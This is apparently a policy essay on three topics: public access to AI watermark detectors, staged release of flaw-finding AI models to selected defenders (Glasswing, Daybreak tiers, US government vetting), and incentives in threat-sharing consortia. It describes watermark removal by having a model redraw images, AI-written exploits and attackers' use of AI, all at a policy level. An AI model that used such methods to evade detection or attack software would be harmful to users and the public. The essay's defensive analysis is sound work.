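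The companies' confidence in their technology mainly explains which detectors they were willing to open. Rijo cites a Google test in which the SynthID version for outside partners still found 99.72% of marks after the worst of the common edits, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method found 83.37%. These results are good, but the test covered everyday changes such as cropping and compression more than deliberate attacks, and the results may not apply to the version behind the portal. Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If every file were unmarked, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

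The California Assembly committee was much less confident about watermarks. It described the technology as in its infancy and wrote that screenshots and ordinary editing programs could remove marks fairly easily. That is true of some watermarks, but Google designed SynthID to survive such changes. The committee's analysis shows that confidence in the security of watermarks was not the reason lawmakers required public checks.

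The companies' plans and the laws also influenced each other. The senator who wrote SB 1000 argued that the 2024 act no longer described the leading technologies accurately, and the rewritten act gave companies the right to use shared tools and limit misuse. TechNet, an industry group, supported the bill but asked for more changes. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the EU's marking rules, who credited California's act with an "instrumental role" in shaping them. Because the two sets of rules are similar, a company can build one public tool for both.

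Law probably had the most influence on when OpenAI opened its checks to the public, and product strategy on how far Google extended access to its own. Neither would have been enough if the companies had expected public queries to ruin the watermark. They don't seem to have the same confidence about text or forensic detection, where access is still mostly restricted.

### Did public access increase evasion?

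If opening a watermark detector to everyone makes it much easier to evade, evasion should have risen after May 2026 for OpenAI's images and after October for Google's. The companies' announcements include no figures on evasion, and Google's count of verification requests doesn't separate forgers' checks from other people's. Two months is also a short time to see the portal's effect, especially as the Gemini checks were already public.

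A company could measure the effect with the fingerprints that Gowal and colleagues describe. Suppose it uses fingerprints to find 10,000 of its own images on social media each month, and the detector finds no watermark in 100 of them. If that number rises to 300 after the company opens the detector to the public, people may be removing watermarks more often. The number could also rise because a platform started compressing images more heavily, so the company would need to compare several platforms. This method needs no access to users' uploads, but it misses images that a forger has changed so much that the fingerprint no longer matches.

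Even a clear rise in watermark removal wouldn't show that public access to the detector had caused it. Forgers can have another AI model redraw a marked image, which may remove the watermark without any query to the detector. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust against weak, readily available models of this kind, but that claim doesn't cover stronger ones. If redrawing works well, watermarks will disappear more often as image models improve, whether or not the public can use the detector.

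## What happened when AI tools that find software flaws went to selected defenders first?

Companies have been much slower to open strong tools for finding software flaws to everyone than to open watermark checks, because someone with such a tool could break into computers, while someone who fools a watermark check gets a misleading picture past it. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders AI models that were stronger, or less restricted, than those available to the public. They wanted defenders to have time to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable models.

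### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company argued that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have equally capable models. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

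Anthropic also had no reliable way to prevent misuse. An engineer and an intruder can ask a model the same question about the same code, so a safeguard strict enough to stop the intruder will often block the engineer too. The company planned to refine its safeguards on a less capable model first.

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Other organisations that maintain critical software brought the number of recipients to about 50. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Starting with the makers of widely used software also helps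 people who could never have got access to the model, because when Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement didn't list those requirements.

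Anthropic also changed what partners could tell outsiders. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that the original agreements included confidentiality protections, which partners had asked for because they feared becoming targets. In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership. They could also share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

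Keeping findings confidential was a problem because the same faulty code can be in dozens of companies' products. The new terms let each partner share findings at its own discretion. But a critic quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) objected that no law or industry convention governs how partners use that discretion, and asked how a partner would know which outsiders had the same flaw. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could help identify them.

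### What the partners found

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

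The total of 10,000 may be too high because severity ratings are often wrong. When reviewers checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the partners accepted the model's ratings, and those ratings were equally unreliable, the true figure would be about 6,200. Partners who know their own code may have corrected many ratings before reporting them, so the overcount is probably smaller.

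Even 6,200 serious flaws would be a remarkable result for about 50 organisations in a few weeks. But the count doesn't measure how much safer people became, since repairs to open-source software lagged far behind the discoveries. We also can't tell from it how many of the flaws an older model would have found with the same budget.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, separated finding flaws from writing exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the tests that sceptics had cited to argue that the two models were equally good used an earlier, weaker version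 of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, the partners had also begun spending far more on the search, and some of the rise may have come from the free credits rather than a better model. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, whose maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

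Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so we can learn little from it about ordinary software. But others with early access had similar doubts. A researcher quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or years.

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, the more dangerous ability, while defenders mostly needed help finding and repairing flaws. Exploits also help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from checking false alarms. Still, most defenders could probably have gotten much of the benefit from a version that found flaws but refused to exploit them.

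### Sharing the model's results

Anthropic moved towards this kind of release on June 9, when it made Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, available to the public. Safeguards blocked some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic conceded that this would also divert some legitimate security work.

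In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a second route, in which business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They would receive a list of flaws with suggested patches but couldn't give Mythos 5 their own instructions, such as a request for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, and offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source software.

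This is a good compromise for a company that wants to check its own code. It protects open-source software less well, because anyone can download it, claim a legitimate reason to scan it and receive a precise report of its unfixed flaws. The service therefore has to check whose code it is scanning as well as limit what it returns.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI relied more on checking applicants and less on choosing partners. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, then added more tiers for people who could show they were defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. In April, when Anthropic had about 50 partners, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme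 is now part of Daybreak.

Individuals must be at least 18 and pass an identity check that includes a government ID. Since September 1 they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without one go back to ordinary access. A company applies through an administrator and may have to describe its security skills and planned work. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could improve others' security. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

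There are two tiers above ordinary access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved businesses |
| Main uses | Reviewing and patching code, and planning for threats | Studying malware, responding to attacks, sorting flaw reports and checking patches | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, and controlled research into flaws |
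| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol, but usually not from the newest | Fewer refusals, including from GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised cybersecurity models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Even approved users get the standard safeguards until they or their administrator turn on the extra access. They can use it only on systems they own or have permission to test.

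Red allows much more advanced security work than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an in-house test of how often models completed advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests that general models usually refuse, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But it shows that Blue offers little to an independent researcher who needs to test whether a flaw is exploitable, and individuals can't apply for Red.

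By October, Anthropic had adopted a similar system. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. An organisation applies once, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier it qualifies for, usually within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without reapplying.

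The security conditions are also more concrete than in June. Organisations with Defense Access have until December 15 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the passwords that let software call the model. Until then, each key expires after seven days. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse, but some customers are exempt.

### The US government's list

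In June, the American government began deciding who could use these models. President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review in which developers can give the government early access to powerful models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the government may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

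On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the government went beyond voluntary measures and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline until July 1.

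Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 government-approved customers, whom it didn't name. OpenAI had concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for the most serious risk, but limited the release at the administration's request. It described the arrangement as temporary and said that government approval of customers shouldn't become "the long-term default".

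Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the lack of any law or process and said the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access.

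The White House says it finalised its review framework on August 1, but the standards for testing models are classified. The government also set up a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies get advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued four government offices on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Allen (2026) points out in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Congress never passed a law creating the process.

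There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on known questions. That risk doesn't justify hiding the rules for admitting companies.

### Access from Europe

All eleven outside launch partners were American. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test Mythos Preview in the spring, but testing a model does not repair a country's software. The June expansion added organisations from other countries, and the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

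Ten days after that announcement, the American order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. European organisations could therefore persuade Anthropic to give them access and still lose it because of a US government decision. Fox had warned in *5 Takes on Mythos* that middle powers were losing access to strategically important capabilities.

Anthropic's October rules keep this dependence for Specialized Access, the most powerful tier. The company reviews every new applicant for that tier together with the US government, and says the two are working to admit more organisations abroad. In all tiers, it also considers whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. This is sensible for security, but it may count against a company because of its country's laws rather than its own conduct.

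ENISA's access to the model also doesn't extend to a German hospital or a Polish power company. ENISA could warn them about flaws, now that partners may share findings, but they would have to apply for their own access to scan their own software. Those that need only a list of flaws and patches could instead use a product such as Claude Security, which carries less risk that somebody would misuse the underlying model.

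### How long did the head start last?

Fable 5 went on public sale 63 days after Mythos Preview reached its first partners, but this didn't end the defenders' head start, because Fable 5's safeguards still blocked much of the work that made Mythos useful to an attacker. A better end point is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model.

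Forecasts of that date varied widely. Fox thought one to two years was realistic. In its June announcement, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. By the end of June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made restricting access pointless. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models usually trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025.

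Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave a similar estimate in October. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A lag of that length, counted from April 7, would end between October 7 and November 7. Mythos Preview might have taken longer than average to match, because it was unusually far ahead of the trend.

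Open-weight models seem to have caught up in about the time the average suggested. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks. Moonshot AI released the weights in November. Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, so the first partners' lead over people with open-weight models lasted no more than seven to eight months. Neither model completed the hardest network, and breaking into simulated networks is only one measure of skill.

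Partners who joined later had less time. Let H be the length of the head start in days, a the delay before an organisation gets access, and r the time it then needs to find a flaw, repair it and get the update to its users. Then

time to spare = H − a − r

Suppose H is 210 days, which puts the end in early November, and r is 90 days:

| When the organisation got access | Days of head start left | Days to spare after the repair |
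|---|---|---|
| April 7, with the first partners | 210 | 120 |
| June 2, with the expansion | 154 | 64 |
| October 6, under Anthropic's new programme | 28 | −62 |

Organisations that joined in October could still benefit from the model, but they would probably be repairing flaws while attackers had a comparable tool. Organisations that depended on software from the first partners were better off, even without access to the model, if they installed the updates.

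Installing updates quickly matters more as open-weight models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for flaws whose fixes Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A published fix may therefore help attackers before it reaches users.

Attackers were also using AI during the defenders' head start. On May 11, less than five weeks after Glasswing began, Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale, Insurance Journal reported. The partners had more capable models, but criminals could already do damage with weaker ones.

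In October, so many critical flaws became public in a short time that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the risks of AI models began to materialise. The disclosures may mean that the defenders' head start was ending, but they could also have come from defenders finding and reporting more flaws. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs.

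### Was it right to let some defenders go first?

The argument for giving defenders a head start is that defence takes longer than attack. According to Anthropic's May update, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and users then had to install the patch. An attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. If both sides had received Mythos Preview on April 7, attackers could have exploited the flaws it found while defenders were still testing their first patches.

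Uren's point about open-weight models doesn't defeat this argument, because a head start is meant to be temporary. Seven months is long enough to repair many flaws in software whose makers have staff and a reliable way to deliver updates. The head start helps much less with software that volunteers maintain or that nobody updates. Nobody knows how many attacks the early repairs prevented, because there is no comparable group of companies that had the same software but no access to the tools.

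A stronger objection is that Anthropic published no criteria when it chose the first 50. In its defence, the company was acting quickly, and it was understandable to choose partners by the importance of their software. A public application process would have taken time, and every month of delay would have used up part of the lead. This defence weakened as the programme grew. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and lobbying favours organisations with good connections over those that could prevent the most harm.

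Anthropic's October rules are an improvement. Applicants now know that the company considers the nature of their work, whether it can verify them, their legal environment and whom they ultimately serve. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might put the model to other uses. But the rules give no weights or thresholds, so an applicant still can't predict the decision. The government's list is harder to defend because it has no published criteria.

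The head start also favoured large companies. This was partly unavoidable, because makers of important software are often large, and their customers gained from the repairs. But Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, and they could learn to use the strongest model months before smaller rivals. In August, Anthropic was already working with its partners to build products on Mythos 5. In October, other companies could apply to use the model for customers' security work, but could only register their interest in building products.

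This objection concerns rivals' lost sales, so it applies even if everyone benefits from safer software. It would help to let any security company that meets the same conditions build the same kind of product. OpenAI's wider admission comes closer to this, though Red still requires approval. But every added user is another possible leak, and outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos even while it had few authorised users.

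The companies also profit from deciding who gets access. Axios described selective access as giving Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", since they could keep dangerous abilities from attackers while selling them to defenders. Epoch AI's review found that the advance in writing exploits was real, but the commercial motive makes the companies' choice of customers harder to trust, especially when outsiders can't compare the organisations that got access with those that didn't.

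Handing the decision to the government in June didn't solve the problem. Officials had more authority than a company to weigh national security threats, but they disclosed less about their reasons, and their decisions cut off defenders abroad. Their review also doesn't cover open-weight models, whose release does the most to end defenders' head start.

When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body drawn from the public and private sectors might eventually be best placed to run such work. It could publish the criteria, hear appeals and check whether small or foreign organisations were at a disadvantage. It would have to act quickly, because a refused applicant that waits three months for an appeal loses almost half of a seven-month lead. Under the October rules, Anthropic alone still decides on applicants for the lower tiers, and it reviews applicants for the top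 tier with the US government.

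## How do information-sharing groups work, and why do members hold back?

Members of an information-sharing consortium supply one another, unlike the partners in Project Glasswing, whom Anthropic chose and supplied with the same tool. A bank that discovers a new kind of fraud warns other banks and hopes they will do the same. Members mostly exchange warnings, fingerprints and advice, so a small forum can benefit from what a large platform's detector finds without having the detector. This depends on members supplying warnings, and many supply few or none.

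### One warning, from detection to action

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began when police contacted Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about an investigation into child abuse images. Meta found signs of a network in which adults paid for access to children. It reported its findings to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and prepared a warning for the other companies in Lantern.

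Lantern calls such a warning a signal. It can be a web address, a hash, a keyword or the details of an account. Before uploading a signal, a member has to check by hand that it concerns child sexual abuse and breaks the member's own rules. The member may share only what is necessary and proportionate. Signals can still include personal data, because the account name is often the most useful part. If the apparent offender is a child, the member has to check more carefully, and the Tech Coalition helps the member send the signal only to the company directly involved.

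The member also adds at least one label from an agreed list, for example to show the type of abuse or that the authorities already know about it. These labels describe the signal, unlike the traffic-light labels that limit who may see it. The signal then goes into ThreatExchange, a system that Meta built and lets Lantern use for free.

Other members look for matches on their own services. Lantern never closes an account automatically, so each company has to investigate and find a breach of its own rules before closing one. In this case Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, found 18 accounts with links to suspected sales or purchases of abuse images. It closed them and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. The Tech Coalition says Block would have struggled to connect the payments with abuse without Meta's information. Members can also report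 what they did with a signal, so the sender learns whether it was useful.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2017, runs a similar process with less personal data. A member that finds a terrorist video adds its hash and a label to a shared database, but no information about the user. Other platforms that find a match decide for themselves what to do. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), GIFCT activated its emergency procedure after an attacker live-streamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on December 16, 2025. By the end of the year, the database held 6,652 hashes labelled with that attack.

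### Four designs

The oldest of these groups are the information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which serve industries such as banking and electricity. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) traces them to a US presidential directive that encouraged each industry to set one up. The newest is based on an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. By March 2025, the Forum's members also included Amazon and Meta, and all of them had signed the agreement.

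| | ISACs | GIFCT | Lantern | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Organisations in one industry | Online platforms and AI companies | Technology companies and financial institutions | Large AI developers |
| What they share | Signs of cyberattacks, software flaws and advice | Hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content | Web addresses, hashes, keywords and account details | Flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities |
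| Main rules | Each centre sets its own | Public rules against terrorism, user appeals, transparency reports and a human-rights commitment | Vetting, a legal agreement, checks by hand and a yearly compliance review | A common agreement among the members |
| Size | Varies by industry | 39 members and about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025 | 31 members at the end of 2025, and 983,602 signals that year | Six companies at signing |

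Some members of a group don't use its main tool. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that use its hash database or are connecting to it, and the list counts Meta, Facebook and Instagram separately. Membership also changes. Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox were among seven members that joined GIFCT in 2025. X, a founding member under its old name, Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work.

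BSR, the consultancy that assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights, pointed out in GIFCT (2022) that the platforms terrorists are most likely to exploit may have the most to gain from joining but may also be far from meeting the entry rules. Since 2025 GIFCT has run its own advisory programme for applicants, which helped three platforms publish their first transparency reports that year.

The AI developers' agreement covers more sensitive material. If one company finds a way to make models ignore their safeguards, a warning lets the others test their own models before many people learn about it. But the warning may also reveal a weakness that a competitor could mention to customers, or a research result that the company would prefer to keep private.

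In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. One company may see only a few thousand unusual requests, but several companies together may recognise the same customer behind many accounts. Bloomberg also reported that the companies were sharing only a limited amount because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

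### Why a firm gains by withholding

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled the decision to share as an economic problem. In their model, each firm spends money on security, and some of what it learns is useful to others. Sharing lets every firm reach the same level of security at a lower cost. But a firm saves money only from the information it receives, so each is tempted to free-ride by taking the others' information and withholding its own.

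An example with invented numbers shows the temptation. Firms A and B face the same attackers. When one firm shares, each dollar it spends on security gives the other 25 cents' worth of extra protection. In thousands of dollars, a firm that spends x and receives warnings from a firm that spends y has

yearly cost = x + 10,000 / (x + 0.25y)

The second part is the firm's expected losses from attacks, which fall as its protection rises. If the other firm sends no warnings, the 0.25y term is zero. Either way, the firm's cost is lowest when total protection reaches 100. A firm that receives no warnings spends $100,000 and expects to lose another $100,000 to attacks. If both firms share, each needs to spend only $80,000, because the other's warnings provide the remaining $20,000 of protection.

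Sharing also takes staff time and legal advice, which might cost $10,000 a year. The total costs, in thousands of dollars, are then:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A pays 190, B pays 190 | A pays 210, B pays 175 |
| **A withholds** | A pays 175, B pays 210 | A pays 200, B pays 200 |

A pays less by withholding, whether or not B shares. The same is true for B, so both withhold and pay $200,000 each, although they would pay only $190,000 each if both shared. When B shares, A saves $15,000 by withholding, which is $5,000 more than the cost of sharing. The extra saving arises because, without A's warnings, B spends more on its own security and so has more information to share.

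Even firms that share honestly will spend too little, because each ignores the benefit to the other. In the example, each spends $80,000, but about $89,000 each would be best for the two together.

A group can change the incentives by sending warnings only to members that contribute. Under this rule, if B shares, A pays $200,000 by withholding and $190,000 by sharing. But members can satisfy the rule with worthless warnings, and it would cut off a small forum that has nothing to report and badly needs help. The rule would also fail if sharing cost each firm more than $20,000 a year, because both would then be better off alone.

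Some other models are more encouraging. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing information and spending on security can reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more in highly competitive industries. The two-firm example also leaves out the fact that real members deal with one another for years, so rivals may stop contacting a bank that never helps them.

### How much members contribute

Lantern's figures partly fit the theory. Of its 31 members at the end of 2025, only 15 had shared signals that year, while 21 had reported results from using signals. Eight members, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, weren't yet contributing regularly. Participation was still clearly higher than in 2024, when eight companies had shared signals and nine had reported results.

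Besides free-riding, practical obstacles may explain why some members contribute little. Four members hadn't finished setting up their access to ThreatExchange, and one had joined only in late December. Another 22 used the platform's web pages, while five had connected their own software to it. A company whose staff have to enter signals by hand may contribute little even if it wants to help. The Tech Coalition accepts that new members need time to prepare, so it doesn't expect them to contribute immediately.

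Counting signals can also give a misleading picture of how useful a group is. Members shared nearly a million in 2025, about as many as in all the previous years together. But most of the results they reported were lower than those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*:

| Result of using signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that companies acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
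| Web addresses that they blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content that they removed or acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

One reason may be that members shared fewer account details, which can lead straight to an offender. These made up only 0.7% of the signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition also acknowledges that some signals describe old activity that other companies have already dealt with. But companies report results voluntarily and have changed how they track them, so the true fall may be smaller than the table shows.

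GIFCT has trouble getting members to check one another's work. A member can say whether it agrees that a hash belongs in the database, but this takes time and mostly helps other companies. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, the same share GIFCT (2025) reported for the end of 2024.

The size of GIFCT's database is also a poor guide to what members contribute. They added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct images, videos and texts stayed at about 408,000. Many of the new hashes may belong to altered copies of files already in the database, though the count could also have stayed flat because members remove old items. The database holds 119,764 hashes linked to a single killing in Udaipur, India, and three linked to an attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky.

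The US government has had similar problems with Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies and public bodies use it to send each other technical signs of cyberattacks. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The main cause was that one federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, which suggests that the service depended on very few suppliers despite having many users.

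In 2020, the inspector general had also found that many of the indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on them. For example, a hospital that receives only an internet address can't tell whether a criminal is using it now or used it two years ago. Recipients who get little value from a service have less reason to contribute good warnings of their own.

### Antitrust, privacy and liability

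Sharing also exposes companies to legal risk. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies may fear that a joint decision to block a customer or supplier will look like such an agreement. Privacy law may forbid them to pass on a customer's details. A person harmed by a false warning may sue the company that sent it. A group of advisers from outside the federal government concluded that limiting liability would do most to help companies share information about risks in their supply chains, according to CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing of SCRI* (2025).

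In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for warnings about cyberattacks. The Act gives companies antitrust and liability protections, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). It also exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and lets them keep legal privilege over it, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. In return, before sharing a warning, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

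The act covers signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. A company that warns others about a software flaw can probably rely on it, but a platform that warns others about a political deepfake probably can't. Lantern's members must sign a legal agreement with one another, and GIFCT's members must do the same before using the hash database. These agreements can settle members' obligations to each other, but they can't stop a user or a regulator from suing.

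Even the companies that the act covers can't count on it for long. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It then expired again, and on February 3 President Trump signed a law that extended it to September 30, 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the extension applied retroactively to the first expiry.

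The protections were still in force in early December 2026, under a temporary measure that expires on December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Trump administration also wants a long renewal. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

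On December 8, the House introduced a spending bill that would keep the government open until March 19 and extend the act again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, adds that Paul will stop chairing the committee next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate. That may make a long renewal easier.

Sharing warnings remains legal during a lapse, but the lapse removes what Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* calls the legal foundation for the practice. A company's lawyers then have to work out which warnings it can still send safely. A later renewal may cover warnings sent during the gap, but companies can't know that when deciding whether to send them. In the two-firm example, this extra legal work raises the cost of sharing, and if that cost exceeds $20,000, neither firm gains by sharing.

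### How one mistake spreads

If a platform wrongly removes a news report because it contains footage of an attack, people can still find the report elsewhere. But if the platform also adds the report's hash to a shared database, other members may remove it too.

The mistake spreads further when fewer members check matches themselves. Suppose 20 platforms carry the report. Fifteen have staff who check each match and notice the error 90% of the time, and the other five remove every match automatically. On average, 6.5 platforms will remove the report.

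Small platforms are more likely to skip the check because they have fewer people to do it, according to Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among companies and human-rights experts. The summary adds that wrongful removals fall more heavily on groups such as Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages. Users may never learn why their posts disappeared, and the removed footage may have been evidence of a crime.

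The risk is greater when members share account details. A hash match concerns one file, while a warning about an account may lead several companies to cut off the same person. Now that Lantern has admitted financial institutions, that person could also lose a payment account. BSR advised Lantern's members to act on a signal only after checking it thoroughly, and warned that companies need dedicated staff for this.

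Wrong entries can be hard to remove from a database. Lantern's members can delete only the signals they uploaded themselves, so a company that finds another's mistake has to persuade that company to correct it. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but the total doesn't show how many were wrong, because some may have reached the end of their permitted storage time and the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal.

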